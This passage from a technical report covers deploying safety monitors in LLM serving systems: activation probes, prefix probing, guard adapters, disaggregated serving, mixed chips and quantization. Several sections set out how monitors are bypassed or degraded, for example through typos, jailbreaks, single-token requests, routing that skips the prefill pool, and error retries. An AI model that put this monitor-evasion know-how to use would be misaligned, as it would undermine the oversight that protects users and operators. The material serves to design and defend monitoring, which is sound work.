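Last-token probes avoid most of these gaps but depend on a single activation, which small changes in the text can disturb. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard and measured how far the activation at that token turned. It turned by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, compared with about 35 degrees between the last-token activations of different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. About ten tokens after the typo, less than 15% of the effect remained.

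This makes mistakes at the end of a message especially harmful to a last-token probe. The researchers trained one to recognise malicious prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. It detected 97.4% of malicious prompts, but 85.4% after about three small edits per message, such as a typo in the last word and a full stop in place of a question mark.

| Probe | Change in detection, edits near the end | Change in detection, typos in every second word |
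|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 points | −3.8 points |
| MultiMax, all tokens | −0.5 points | −3.9 points |
| Small neural network, averaged over all tokens | −0.3 points | −16.8 points |

Attention and MultiMax probes handle typos better than the last-token probe, but they lose most of their input when the prompt tokens are cached. David and colleagues found a way to make the last-token probe robust to typos without adding tokens to its input.

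1. After prefill, the engine adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens to the user's message.
2. It runs the model on the suffix, which uses the prompt's keys and values from the cache.
3. The probe reads the last token of the suffix, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded.
4. The engine discards the suffix's keys and values and generates the reply from the original prompt.

With this forked suffix, a retrained probe detected 99.3% of unedited malicious prompts and 98.7% of edited ones. Training the original probe on examples with typos instead still left a loss of 3.7 points. The suffix takes up 4.4 MB of cache in the running example until the engine discards it. On an A100, it added less than 4 ms for a single prompt but 71 to 135 ms for a batch of 32, which is long enough to interrupt other users' replies.

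Unfamiliar attacks reduce the probe's accuracy more than typos do. When David and colleagues tested the probe on datasets it hadn't been trained on, it detected only 39% of malicious prompts at the same false-alarm rate. Adding the suffix raised this to 47%.

A follow-up paper, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), examines what the suffix should say. The best suffixes ask the model to classify the message. For example, one 29-token suffix tells it to begin its answer by labelling the input "malicious" or "benign". The model never writes this answer, but the instruction changes the activation that the probe reads.

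On datasets outside the training data, this suffix raised the chance that the probe ranks a malicious prompt above a harmless one from 89.8% to 93.6% in Llama. The gain was 3.2 points in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen, where the probe was already good. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well by this measure. But at a strict threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the real labels raised Llama's average detection rate from 31% to 51%, while "A" and "B" lowered it to about 23%. The suffix also helped attention and MultiMax probes. David and Fomin tested only chat-style prompts, so the results may not carry over to agents that read code, tables or the output of other programs.

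### Asking how the model would begin its reply

A monitor can use the cache without reading any activations. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, add possible openings of a reply to the prompt and compare how likely the model finds them. One opening might be "Of course, let's work through this step by step", and another "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that". The score is

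average log-probability per token of the refusals − the same average for the agreements

If the averages are −0.5 for the refusals and −2.0 for the agreements, the score is 1.5. A high score suggests a harmful prompt. The method uses around a dozen openings, which at ten tokens each would add about 120 tokens to the example prompt, or 1.5% of its length. The cache avoids computing the prompt again, which cut the time for the check from 246 ms to 15 ms on Llama-3.1-70B.

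Average F1 over five datasets ranged from 78.6 to 86.1 across eight models. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored slightly higher than WildGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard, which both averaged 85.6. On WildGuardTest, however, which contains many jailbreaks, Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 81.5, compared with 89.7 for Qwen3Guard. This weakness is expected because a jailbreak works by making a refusal less likely, which also lowers the detection score.

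The openings have to suit the model. With the openings Yang and colleagues wrote by hand, the score ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one only 30% of the time on Qwen3-8B, which is worse than guessing. They therefore used an automatic search to find openings, which raised the figure to 84%.

### Guard models that borrow the cache

An adapter can turn the served model into its own guard. The usual kind, LoRA, adds small corrections to the weights that apply from the first token, so the guard's keys and values differ from those in the cache. In the running example, the guard would have to process all 8,192 tokens again and store another 1.2 GB of cache.

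Activated LoRA applies the corrections only after a short sequence of tokens that switches the adapter on. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) proves that the computation for all tokens before this sequence is identical to the served model's, so the guard can use the existing cache. Likewise, if the guard checks the prompt first, the served model can reuse the guard's prefill.

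Greenewald and colleagues trained both kinds of adapter for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B to detect jailbreaks. On 3,282 prompts from datasets not used in training, the activated version was right 92.5% of the time and ordinary LoRA 94.3%. The activated version found 86.3% of the jailbreaks and ordinary LoRA found 89.8%, and both raised false alarms on just over 1% of harmless prompts. In timing tests with other tasks, the activated adapters responded two to seven times as fast as ordinary LoRA on prompts of 250 tokens, and more than 20 times as fast for most models on the longest prompts.

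The switching sequence for one of Greenewald and colleagues' other tasks has four tokens. If a guard needed four tokens and one more for its answer, checking the example reply after each of its 16 chunks would add 80 tokens, compared with 135,424 for a separate classifier that rereads everything. Each of the adapter's tokens takes more compute than a token in a small classifier because it goes through the full served model, but the total is still tiny. Greenewald and colleagues tested jailbreak detection only on prompts, so its accuracy on half-finished replies is unknown.

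*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) describes ToRA, a system that checks every token of the reply. ToRA adds a second row to each decode step for the guard. Both rows use the same weights and cache, and in the upper half of the layers the guard's row also goes through an adapter. The guard computes keys and values for the current token and discards them after use. In a separate test, a guard with its own cache was no more accurate.

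With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, ToRA increased the time per token by 3.5%. Qwen3Guard's streaming version, which was the same size as the served model, increased it by 86%. With each monitor's threshold set to flag 5% of safe replies, ToRA detected 83.6% of unsafe replies, Qwen3Guard detected 84.7%, and a probe on the served model's hidden states detected 71.8%.

ToRA is designed for a device with one user, where the chip has arithmetic capacity to spare during decode. Zibakhsh and colleagues calculate that the guard adds 41% to the arithmetic with 4,000 tokens of context. A server with a large batch, or one that already uses its spare capacity for speculative decoding, would have less capacity left for this work, and the delay could be much larger than 3.5%.

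## Separate machines for prefill and decode

Disaggregated serving runs prefill on one pool of machines and decode on another, so it moves the KV cache between machines for every request, not only when prompts share text. The prompt's activations stay on the prefill machine.

### Why operators split the phases

The main reason to run prefill and decode on separate machines is to prevent generation stalls, in which a long prompt slows other users' replies. Chunked prefill only spreads each stall over several steps.

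Operators can also size the pools separately. With 64 requests in decode, the example request uses about 160 ms of a decode machine's time. Its prefill takes 75 ms if the system prompt is cached, so one prefill machine can supply about two decode machines. Without the cache, prefill takes 300 ms, so the operator needs about two prefill machines for each decode machine.

*Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) counts Splitwise, DistServe and Mooncake among the designs that established the method. These designs differ in where they place work, how they manage the cache and whether they mix hardware. DistServe, for example, searches for the placement and the split across chips that meet latency targets, as *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026) explains. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls the method the industry standard and lists DeepSeek and Google's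 Gemini among its production users.

Whether splitting the phases saves money is less clear. vLLM's *Disaggregated Prefilling (experimental)* says that it doesn't improve throughput and recommends it for controlling latency. But llm-d, an open-source project that runs engines such as vLLM on Kubernetes clusters, lists gains of 10% to 30% measured by Oracle and up to 70% measured by AWS. The gains probably come from tuning each pool for its own phase, which splitting makes possible but doesn't guarantee. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Serving*, a guide to its Dynamo software for coordinating engines, says that a single machine running both phases often does better at low traffic.

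### The handover

llm-d's *Disaggregated Serving* describes the sequence for vLLM:

1. The endpoint picker chooses a decode machine and checks how much of the prompt that machine already has in its cache. If a lot is missing, it also chooses a prefill machine.
2. A small proxy next to the decode engine sends the prompt to the prefill machine with a limit of one output token.
3. The prefill machine processes the prompt and returns transfer parameters, such as its address and the numbers of the cache blocks.
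4. The proxy adds these parameters to the original request and passes it to the decode engine.
5. The decode engine copies the blocks from the prefill machine's GPU memory into its own, then generates the reply and streams it back.

With SGLang, the proxy sends the request to both machines at once, and the prefill machine pushes the cache to the decode machine. AWS's software for its own chips supports both pulling and pushing.

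The engines also differ in which machine produces the first token. According to SGLang's *PD Disaggregation*, the prefill server samples it. In llm-d's setup for vLLM, the proxy uses only the transfer parameters from the prefill machine's response, and the decode machine produces the first token that the user receives. The KV cache doesn't contain the final vector the model uses to choose a token, so the decode machine has to run at least the last prompt token through the layers again. A last-token probe could therefore run on either machine in vLLM, but only on the prefill machine in SGLang.

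None of these guides describes a way to send activations or a monitor's state. There appear to be no published measurements of probes or activation extraction in a disaggregated system, so the consequences for probes below are inferred from how the engines work.

One newer design does send activations, because it runs each layer's attention on one device and its feed-forward block on another. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) notes that this requires two transfers per layer, which would come to about 590 KB per token in the example. A monitor could read this traffic, but the vectors may be a block's input or output rather than the residual stream that the probe needs.

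### Which pool needs which probe

A probe that reads the prompt belongs on the prefill machines, and one that reads the reply belongs on the decode machines. The prompt-only probes that Google DeepMind tested for Gemini could run entirely on the prefill machines.

Running prefill and decode on separate machines changes which requests an inline probe delays. A prompt probe that takes 250 ms pauses 64 replies on a machine that runs both phases, but on a prefill machine it delays only other prompts. It still reduces the prefill machine's capacity. If each prompt takes 300 ms to process, adding the probe means the machine handles 45% fewer prompts. The loss rises to 77% when the system prompt is cached, because caching shortens prefill but not the probe.

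Separate pools also make ordinary Python hooks more practical. Turning CUDA graphs off can almost triple the length of a decode step on a quiet server, but the 20 ms of CPU time needed to launch the kernels adds little to a 300 ms prefill. An operator could turn graphs off in the prefill pool and leave them on in the decode pool. This works less well on the newest chips, where graphs speed up prefill too.

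The two pools may run different models. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) pairs a large decode model with a smaller prefill model, trained together so that the decode model can use the prefill model's cache. This raised prefill throughput by 5% to 7%. The training aligns the caches but doesn't guarantee that the residual streams match, so each pool would need its own probe and tests.

### Sending the probe's state along

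Some probes combine scores from the prompt and the reply. Such a probe starts on the decode machine without the prompt scores unless its state is sent there. The table again assumes ten heads and 4 bytes per number.

| Probe that covers prompt and reply | State to send | Effect if the state is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 4 bytes | Almost none after ten reply tokens |
| Average over the whole text | 8 bytes | The average covers only the reply |
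| MultiMax | 40 bytes | Any peak in the prompt is lost |
| Attention | 80 bytes | Prompt tokens get no weight |
| Probe that compares the reply with the last prompt token | 8,192 bytes | The probe has nothing to compare |

In vLLM, this state could be sent with the transfer parameters. Operators can already include the prompt's token IDs there, so the decode machine doesn't have to tokenize the text again. For the example prompt, those IDs take up roughly 50 KB as text, several times as much as the largest state in the table.

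SGLang's decode machine receives its request before prefill has finished, so the state would have to be sent with the cache. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes a precedent, in which SGLang's developers fixed the transfer of a draft head's extra data so that it reaches the decode machine intact.

The state is useful only if both machines run the same version of the probe. vLLM checks that two machines' cache formats match before the first transfer, but this check wouldn't cover the probe. During an update, a new probe could continue from an old probe's total and produce a meaningless score. Version 0.9 of llm-d can pair prefill and decode machines by software revision, so an operator could avoid the problem by including the probe in that revision.

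It is also reasonable for the prefill machine to send the decode machine nothing for the probe. Attention carries information from the prompt into every reply token's activations, so a probe that reads only the reply still has that context. This probe needs its own threshold, set on scores from replies alone.

### A check during the transfer

A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 GB per second. The example's cache therefore takes

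1.208 GB / 50 GB per second = 24 ms

During this time the user can't receive any of the reply, so a check that takes up to 24 ms after prefill adds no delay. In vLLM, the decode machine then needs another step to produce the first token, so the check can take up to about 44 ms without adding delay.

This is enough time for some of the checks that reuse the cache. The prefill machine still holds the prompt's keys and values, and its GPU can run other work during the transfer. David and colleagues' forked suffix would fit if the machine checked one prompt at a time, and so would the 15 ms comparison of possible reply openings. A batch of 32 suffixes would overrun the window, but on a prefill machine that would delay only other prompts.

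The window depends on how much of the cache is still to be sent when prefill ends.

| Transfer | Left to send after prefill | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cache, 400-gigabit link | 1.2 GB | 24 ms |
| Whole cache, 100-gigabit link | 1.2 GB | 97 ms |
| Whole cache within one server, 450 GB/s | 1.2 GB | 2.7 ms |
| New tokens only, with the system prompt already on the decode machine | 302 MB | 6 ms |
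| Overlapped, in chunks of 2,048 tokens | 302 MB | 6 ms |
| Overlapped, layer by layer in one pass | 34 MB | 0.7 ms |

The last four rows use the 400-gigabit link unless another speed is given. SGLang overlaps the cache transfer with prefill by default. The decode machine reserves space early, and the prefill machine sends one chunk's cache while it computes the next. The "prefill_complete" setting makes the decode machine wait until prefill has finished, which restores the full window. SGLang introduced this setting to save memory on decode machines and warns that it isn't a general improvement in throughput.

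The window for a check can also be longer than the transfer. *ServeTwin* (2026) explains that in systems such as Dynamo, a decode machine fetches a cache only when it has room, and until then the cache waits on the prefill machine. This gives a check more time under heavy load, but an operator can't count on that extra time, so the server should still hold the first token until the verdict arrives.

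### Verdicts that arrive after the handover

Suppose an asynchronous check starts when prefill ends and takes 250 ms. In vLLM, the first token leaves after about 44 ms, and 11 tokens have reached the user by the time of the verdict. Aborting the request on the prefill machine would have no effect, because that machine has already finished its part. The verdict has to reach the front-end server or the decode machine, with an identifier that both sides recognise. Dynamo already cancels a request on all workers when the user disconnects, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Deployment using vLLM*. A monitor could trigger the same cancellation.

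Blocking a prompt between the two machines can leave its cache on the prefill machine. According to llm-d's operations guide for vLLM, if a request ends after prefill but before the decode machine's scheduler has received it, the prefill machine gets no signal to free the cache. The blocks stay there until a 30-second lease expires. A monitor in the proxy that simply dropped harmful requests would cause this with every request it dropped.

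In the example, the system prompt's cache blocks are shared, so each blocked prompt would hold only its own 302 MB. If the prefill machine has 40 GB for caches, about 130 such prompts would fill that space. An attacker could keep it full by sending just over four harmful prompts per second, even if the monitor blocked them all. The proxy could avoid this by passing each blocked request to the decode engine and cancelling it as soon as it is queued there. The decode engine would then signal the prefill machine to free the cache blocks.

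SGLang can hold the memory for longer. According to llm-d's guide for that engine, a prefill machine using the transfer library NIXL can keep a cancelled request's cache until someone restarts the machine. With SGLang's default library, Mooncake, a timeout frees the memory after 300 seconds.

### Retries on another machine

Error handling can undo a monitor's decision to block a prompt. If the prefill machine returns a server error, llm-d's proxy for vLLM sends the whole request to the decode machine, which processes the prompt itself. This keeps the service running when a prefill machine fails, but if a probe blocked a prompt by returning a server error, the decode machine would answer the prompt anyway. The proxy doesn't retry client errors, so a monitor should block prompts by returning a client error.

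Dynamo can also move a reply that is already under way, though this feature is off by default. If a worker fails, the front end sends the prompt and the tokens generated so far to another worker, which continues from there. NVIDIA's *Request Migration Architecture* lists what the front end preserves, including the remaining token limit, the stop conditions and the sampling settings, but the list doesn't include a monitor's state. According to NVIDIA's *Request Migration*, the client doesn't notice the move.

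If the worker fails after 300 reply tokens, the new worker receives a prompt of 8,492 tokens, the last 300 of which the model generated. A last-token probe would then run in the middle of the reply, on text unlike its training data. A reply probe would label token 301 as the first token and lose any earlier peak. The front end could prevent both errors by also sending the original prompt length. The probe could then rebuild its state while the new worker processes the text again, as long as none of that text comes from a cache.

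### Probes on only one pool

An operator may want to start with a probe on just one pool, because each pool needs its own setup and tests. A probe only on the decode machines reads none of the example's prompt in SGLang, and only the last prompt token in vLLM. It can still check the reply, except when SGLang's prefill servers produce it. Those servers can answer single-token requests by themselves, and SGLang's router has an option to send such requests only to them. With that option on, a user could bypass the decode pool's probe by requesting a reply one token at a time and adding each token to the next prompt.

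A probe only on the prefill machines misses the generated tokens, and it also misses some prompts. llm-d can skip the prefill pool when the decode machine already has most of the prompt in its cache, because a transfer would then take longer than it saves. For example, a 50-token follow-up question in a conversation goes straight to the decode machine and is not processed by any probe. Operators control this rule by setting the minimum number of uncached tokens a request must have to use the prefill pool. If they turn on the rule but leave the minimum at its default of 0, every request goes to the decode machine alone, and the probes on the prefill machines receive no traffic.

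Research systems go further. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* lets decode machines process the later messages of a conversation. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* moves some prefill to decode machines with spare capacity. Under the second method, whether a probe reads a prompt would depend on how busy the service is.

SGLang is stricter, because its decode servers can't process prompts, and they reject any request that hasn't been paired with a prefill server. For now, this guarantees that every prompt passes through the prefill pool. A draft change to the engine would let decode servers process prompts too, so after an upgrade, an unchanged monitor on the prefill pool could miss some prompts.

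A prefill probe reads fewer tokens when the prefill and decode machines reuse each other's cache. Normally, only the decode machine has the previous reply's keys and values, so the prefill machine has to compute them again when the user sends a second message. In the example, it would process 562 tokens, the 512 of the reply and 50 new ones, so the probe would read the reply, but only after the second message arrived. vLLM's *NixlConnector Usage Guide* describes an option that lets the prefill machine fetch the reply's cache from the decode machine. The prefill machine then computes little more than the new message, and the probe no longer reads the reply.

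It is safest to put the prompt probe on every machine that can process a prompt, including decode machines that do so only after a failure. Each machine can then report how many prompt tokens it processed and how many its probe scored. A difference would reveal a route that bypasses the probe.

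## Several chip vendors, number formats and clouds

Putting a probe on every machine is harder when the machines contain different chips. Code that reads activations on one vendor's chips may not run on another's, and even if it does, the activations may differ slightly. An operator may also put new machines into service before porting the probe to them. A text classifier outside the engine doesn't need activations, so it avoids the porting and nearly all of the problems caused by numerical differences. However, an operator can also forget to connect the classifier.

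### Who runs one model on several kinds of chip

Anthropic is the clearest case. Its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* describes a strategy based on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. In 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it trains and runs Claude on all three. AMD is now a fourth supplier. In July, James (2026) reported in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* that Anthropic was already using AMD's MI355X, and that the first gigawatt of the newer MI450 would arrive in the first half of 2027.

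The evidence for other developers is weaker. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta built up a mixed fleet of Nvidia chips, AMD chips and its own MTIA chips to reduce costs and its dependence on one vendor. But the paper is about training, and doesn't establish that Meta serves one model on all three. Amazon (2026) names OpenAI as a customer for both Trainium and Cerebras chips, but doesn't say whether the same model runs on both.

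Some services now use two vendors' chips for a single request. Cerebras builds each processor from a whole silicon wafer and keeps the model's weights in memory on the chip, which makes decode very fast. Three projects pair its CS-3 system with another company's chips for prefill.

| Prefill chips | Decode chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct | Cerebras CS-3 | In production in Cerebras's cloud by November 2026 |
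| Nvidia GB300 | Cerebras CS-3 | Announced on December 1, 2026, for Cerebras's cloud this year; deployments at customers' data centres have begun |
| Amazon Trainium | Cerebras CS-3 | Announced in March 2026 for Amazon Bedrock |

*Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that the AMD pairing served GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at five times the throughput per megawatt of Cerebras systems alone. NVIDIA's Dynamo software coordinates the second pairing (NVIDIA, 2026).

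This split makes a prompt probe much easier to add than a reply probe. The prefill engine can be vLLM or SGLang, for which probe software exists, and a partner can bring its own. The decode engine always comes from Cerebras, so an operator can read the reply's activations only if Cerebras provides a way to do it.

Faster decoding also changes the timing of text classifiers. Cerebras reports output speeds of thousands of tokens per second, compared with hundreds on GPUs. At 2,000 tokens per second, the 512-token reply in the running example takes 256 ms. An asynchronous classifier that takes 250 ms would finish when the user already had 500 tokens. The server could instead hold the entire reply, check it in 50 ms and release it after about 306 ms. That is sooner than the 690 ms the user waits for the first checked chunk at 20 ms per token. For replies of ordinary length on such hardware, there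 is little reason to send text before checking it.

### Moving the extraction code

Most of the probe software described so far depends on PyTorch hooks or on CUDA graphs, which exist only on Nvidia's chips. AMD's software has close equivalents to both. TPUs and Trainium rely more heavily on compilers that turn the forward pass into a program before any request arrives. These compilers often merge neighbouring operations, so the residual stream after layer 16 may never exist as a separate table in memory, and a hook would have nothing to read.

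The developer then has to declare the activation, or preferably the probe's score, as an output of the program and recompile it. This can prevent the compiler from merging some operations, which slows the program slightly and may change the rounding.

Engines can number the same activations differently, even on the same chip. *ProbeX* found that the residual stream after layer L in vLLM and SGLang corresponds to entry L + 1 in the list that Hugging Face's software returns. A developer who trains a probe on entry 16 of that list and attaches it to layer 16 in vLLM gets activations from one layer too late, without an error message. Khatri's comparison with Hugging Face's software would reveal the mistake, and an operator could repeat the comparison on each kind of chip.

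Hand-written code for each chip may not be worth the effort for a small probe. *ProbeX* also tested a kernel that selects the activations and computes the score in one operation. The kernel was 4.7 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code on large batches, but no faster at the batch sizes typical of decode. When several probes ran together, Nvidia's standard matrix library was faster than the kernel. Ordinary PyTorch code is also the easiest to move to other chips.

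AI has made porting much faster. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels needed to process prompts for one model on AMD's chips. The work took about three days instead of up to 12 months. The same method could port a probe. But when a new kind of chip can enter service within days, testers have only days to check the monitors that run on it.

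### Why the same prompt gives different activations

Chips round numbers after most operations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 257 rounds to 256:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Chips usually keep running sums in 32 bits, so the errors are far smaller than in this example. But the chips still round many intermediate results to 16 bits, and each layer uses the previous layer's rounded results.

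Kernels from different vendors split long sums in different ways, and so do different kernels on one chip. The engine may choose among a chip's kernels according to the batch size, which changes with the number of other users. In September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines identified this as the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying answers to the same prompt. The programmer Simon Willison quotes their conclusion that services on TPUs and CPUs have the same problem. The researchers rejected another popular explanation, that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, because a typical forward pass contains no operation where this would matter.

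A probe's score for one user's prompt depends slightly on how busy the service is, because load changes the batch size, which can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Thinking Machines published kernels that keep this order the same at every batch size. An operator who used them could reproduce a score exactly on one type of chip, which would help in investigating a disputed verdict. Scores would still differ between two vendors' chips unless their kernels also matched each other.

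### A score that crosses the threshold

Suppose a linear probe reads the last prompt token at layer 16 and blocks prompts that score above 2.0. The score is the sum of 4,096 products. Assume that each product is about 0.05 in size and differs by about 0.5% between a GPU and a TPU, in a random direction. The differences partly cancel, so the typical difference between the two scores is

0.05 × 0.005 × √4,096 = 0.016

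A prompt could score 2.006 on the GPU and be blocked, but score 1.993 on the TPU and be answered.

The GPU and TPU would rarely give different results for the same prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 scores within 0.1 of the threshold, and these scores are spread evenly over that range, the results would differ for about 65 prompts per million. A shift that affects every prompt is more serious. If the TPU's scores were all 0.1 lower, it would let through 500 prompts per million that the GPU would block.

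An operator can correct such a shift without labelled data by running the same prompts on both machines and setting each threshold so that both flag the same share. Random differences will remain, so a user who resends a borderline prompt gets another chance to pass the monitor if the router chooses a different machine. In a cascade, the operator can allow for this by lowering the probe's threshold by about three times the typical difference, to 1.95. This sends another 250 prompts per million to the second stage, which takes very little extra compute.

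A text classifier has a mild form of the same problem, because it is also a model and its scores vary with the chip it runs on and the batch it runs in. The served model's rounding affects the classifier only when it changes the text.

### Fewer bits per weight

Many operators also store a model's weights in fewer bits (quantization), because decode is faster when the chip has less to fetch from memory. A 4-bit format has 16 possible values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces these values evenly across the range of a group of weights and rounds each weight to the closest one. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, the values might be 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.04 then becomes 0, and one of 0.06 becomes 0.1. Better methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to limit the effect of rounding on each layer's output.

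*ProbeX* tested how lower-precision number formats affect probes. Converting the weights or the KV cache to an 8-bit format did not harm the probes, nor did converting the weights to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. Only 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization broke a probe. It reduced a layer-20 privacy probe's chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one by 23 percentage points.

The project also found a way to detect the failure:

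1. Run labelled examples from the probe's development through the quantized model.
2. Subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. The result points in the direction that now separates the two groups.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between this direction and the probe's weights.
4. Divide by the same figure for the original 16-bit model.

Suppose the probe's weights are (1, 0) and the original direction is (0.8, 0.6), so their similarity is 0.8. If quantization turns the direction to (0.1, 0.995), the similarity drops to 0.1 and the ratio to 0.125, so the probe is now measuring mostly the wrong thing. In *ProbeX*'s tests of 53 combinations, the ratio fell to about zero for every broken probe and no others. However, the developer designed the check after seeing these results, so it still needs to be tested on new models and formats. The check requires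 no new labels while the model is in service, but an operator has to keep the old labelled examples.

### Probes that go stale

A much larger study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), had already reached a similar conclusion about quantization. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models in twelve ways and ran the same probes on the changed versions. Accuracy is again the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one, and a probe counts as unusable if its accuracy falls below 70%.

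| Change to the model | Tests | Lost at least 5 points | Became unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all methods | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter trained on a 4-bit model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning, further training that adjusts a model for a new purpose, did far more damage than changing the number format. Duan suggests this is because quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning can change it. The 2,520 tests overlap heavily, since they include several layers and five versions of each probe, and two small models are limited evidence for a general rule. But the difference between the effects of the two kinds of change is large and appeared in both models.

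How often probes got worse also depended on the type of harm. Probes for personal data lost at least five points in 57% of tests, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes that separate dangerous requests from harmless lookalikes in 8%. Probes for personal data may be more fragile because they depend on small details in the text, and two of the adapter types tested had also trained the model to handle such data differently.

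Average accuracy understates the practical loss. For harmful requests, the median loss over all tests was 2.4 points, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the probe's detection rate fell by a median of 10 points. A live service needs a threshold at least that strict. Probes on the reply may also lose more than probes on the prompt. In a small comparison of 12 cases, reply probes lost 8.2 points and prompt probes lost 3.0.

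The information a probe needs usually remains in the model. New probes that Duan trained on the changed models recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. The activations had moved relative to the old probe's weights. For example, if a harmful prompt used to produce the activation (2, 0) and now produces (0, 2), a probe with weights (1, 0) gives it a score of 0 instead of 2.

Duan repaired stale probes by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked for all 111 stale cases in the repair test. Success required recovering only half the lost accuracy, but the privacy probes returned almost exactly to their original level.

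With a linear probe, this repair adds nothing to the computation in service. If A is the map, then

w · (A h) = (Aᵀ w) · h

so the operator can multiply the probe's weights by the map once and use the result as the new probe. The old model has to be available when the operator fits the map. The method might also correct systematic differences between chips, although Duan tested it only on fine-tuned models.

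Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, go further and move a probe to an entirely different model. They choose several hundred example texts, called anchors, and run them through each model. The probe receives the angles between a new activation and the anchors' activations instead of the activation itself:

angle = arccos(u · v ÷ (|u| × |v|))

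Here u is the new activation, v is the activation of an anchor, and both include all of the model's layers. Two models may represent a text with completely different numbers and still place it close to the same anchors. Moving the probe to a new model then requires only running the anchors through that model, without labels.

On two collections of prompts that test for unsafe replies, ordinary probes ranked an unsafe example above a safe one 96.5% and 88.6% of the time. Anchor-based probes did so 94.9% and 87.5% of the time on the model they were trained on. After transfer to another model, with the source probe chosen by its results on the remaining models, they did so 86.4% and 83.6% of the time. These are large losses for a safety monitor, and Bakker and Louizos warn that a transfer can fail even when the new model contains the information. A transferred probe could still provide basic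 monitoring from the day a new model launches until that model's own probe is ready.

The anchor method needs more computation than a linear probe. With 600 anchors, it would need 600 × 147,456 × 2 = 177 million operations per monitored token on the running example's model. That is about 1.1% of the model's own arithmetic, and 600 times as much as a linear probe on all layers. The anchors' activations would take up 177 MB of memory.

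An operator who fine-tunes often and has nobody to retest probes may do better with a text classifier, which Duan acknowledges is easier to reuse across models.

### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and early September 2025, Claude's answers got worse for some users. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced this to three separate faults.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Effect |
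|---|---|---|
| The router sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens | Mainly Anthropic's own service, where it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google Cloud | Worse answers |
| A faulty configuration made unlikely tokens probable | TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts |
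| A compiler bug disturbed the choice among the most likely tokens | TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Poor word choices |

The routing fault began on August 5 and at first affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on September 12 that engineers had found the causes and taken steps to address each. The faults had produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made users' reports hard to interpret. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside commentators pointed to the difficulty of running a service on three hardware platforms.

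A missing monitor could stay hidden in the same way. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and its probe flags 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If 0.8% of requests go to servers without a probe, the daily count falls by 40. Chance alone changes it by about 70 from day to day, so nobody would notice. If the operator counts flags separately for each group of servers, the failure is obvious, because the unmonitored group has no flags in 8,000 requests, where about 40 would be normal.

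The routing was also "sticky", so later requests from the same user tended to go to the same server. A user who reached a server without a probe would probably stay there for the whole conversation. The share of unmonitored traffic would look small on average, but that user's share would be close to 100%.

The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. A test that sends one prompt at a time could miss a similar fault in a probe, so an operator should repeat the test under realistic load. It would also help to send a few known harmful prompts through every route each day to check that the system blocks them.

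The postmortem is evidence about serving systems in general, and Anthropic didn't report that any safety monitor had failed. The compiler bug affected token selection, which happens after the last layer has finished, so it wouldn't have directly affected a residual-stream probe, and such a probe would have been a poor way to discover it. A classifier that reads the reply could have helped detect the separate configuration error by flagging Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.

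### Who can attach a monitor

Claude is available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Anthropic describes it as the only frontier model on all three. The choice of cloud can determine the chip. On Microsoft's Azure, Claude runs on Nvidia's GB300, according to *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure* (Mujtaba, 2026).

What each party can attach depends on whether it controls the engine or only handles the traffic.

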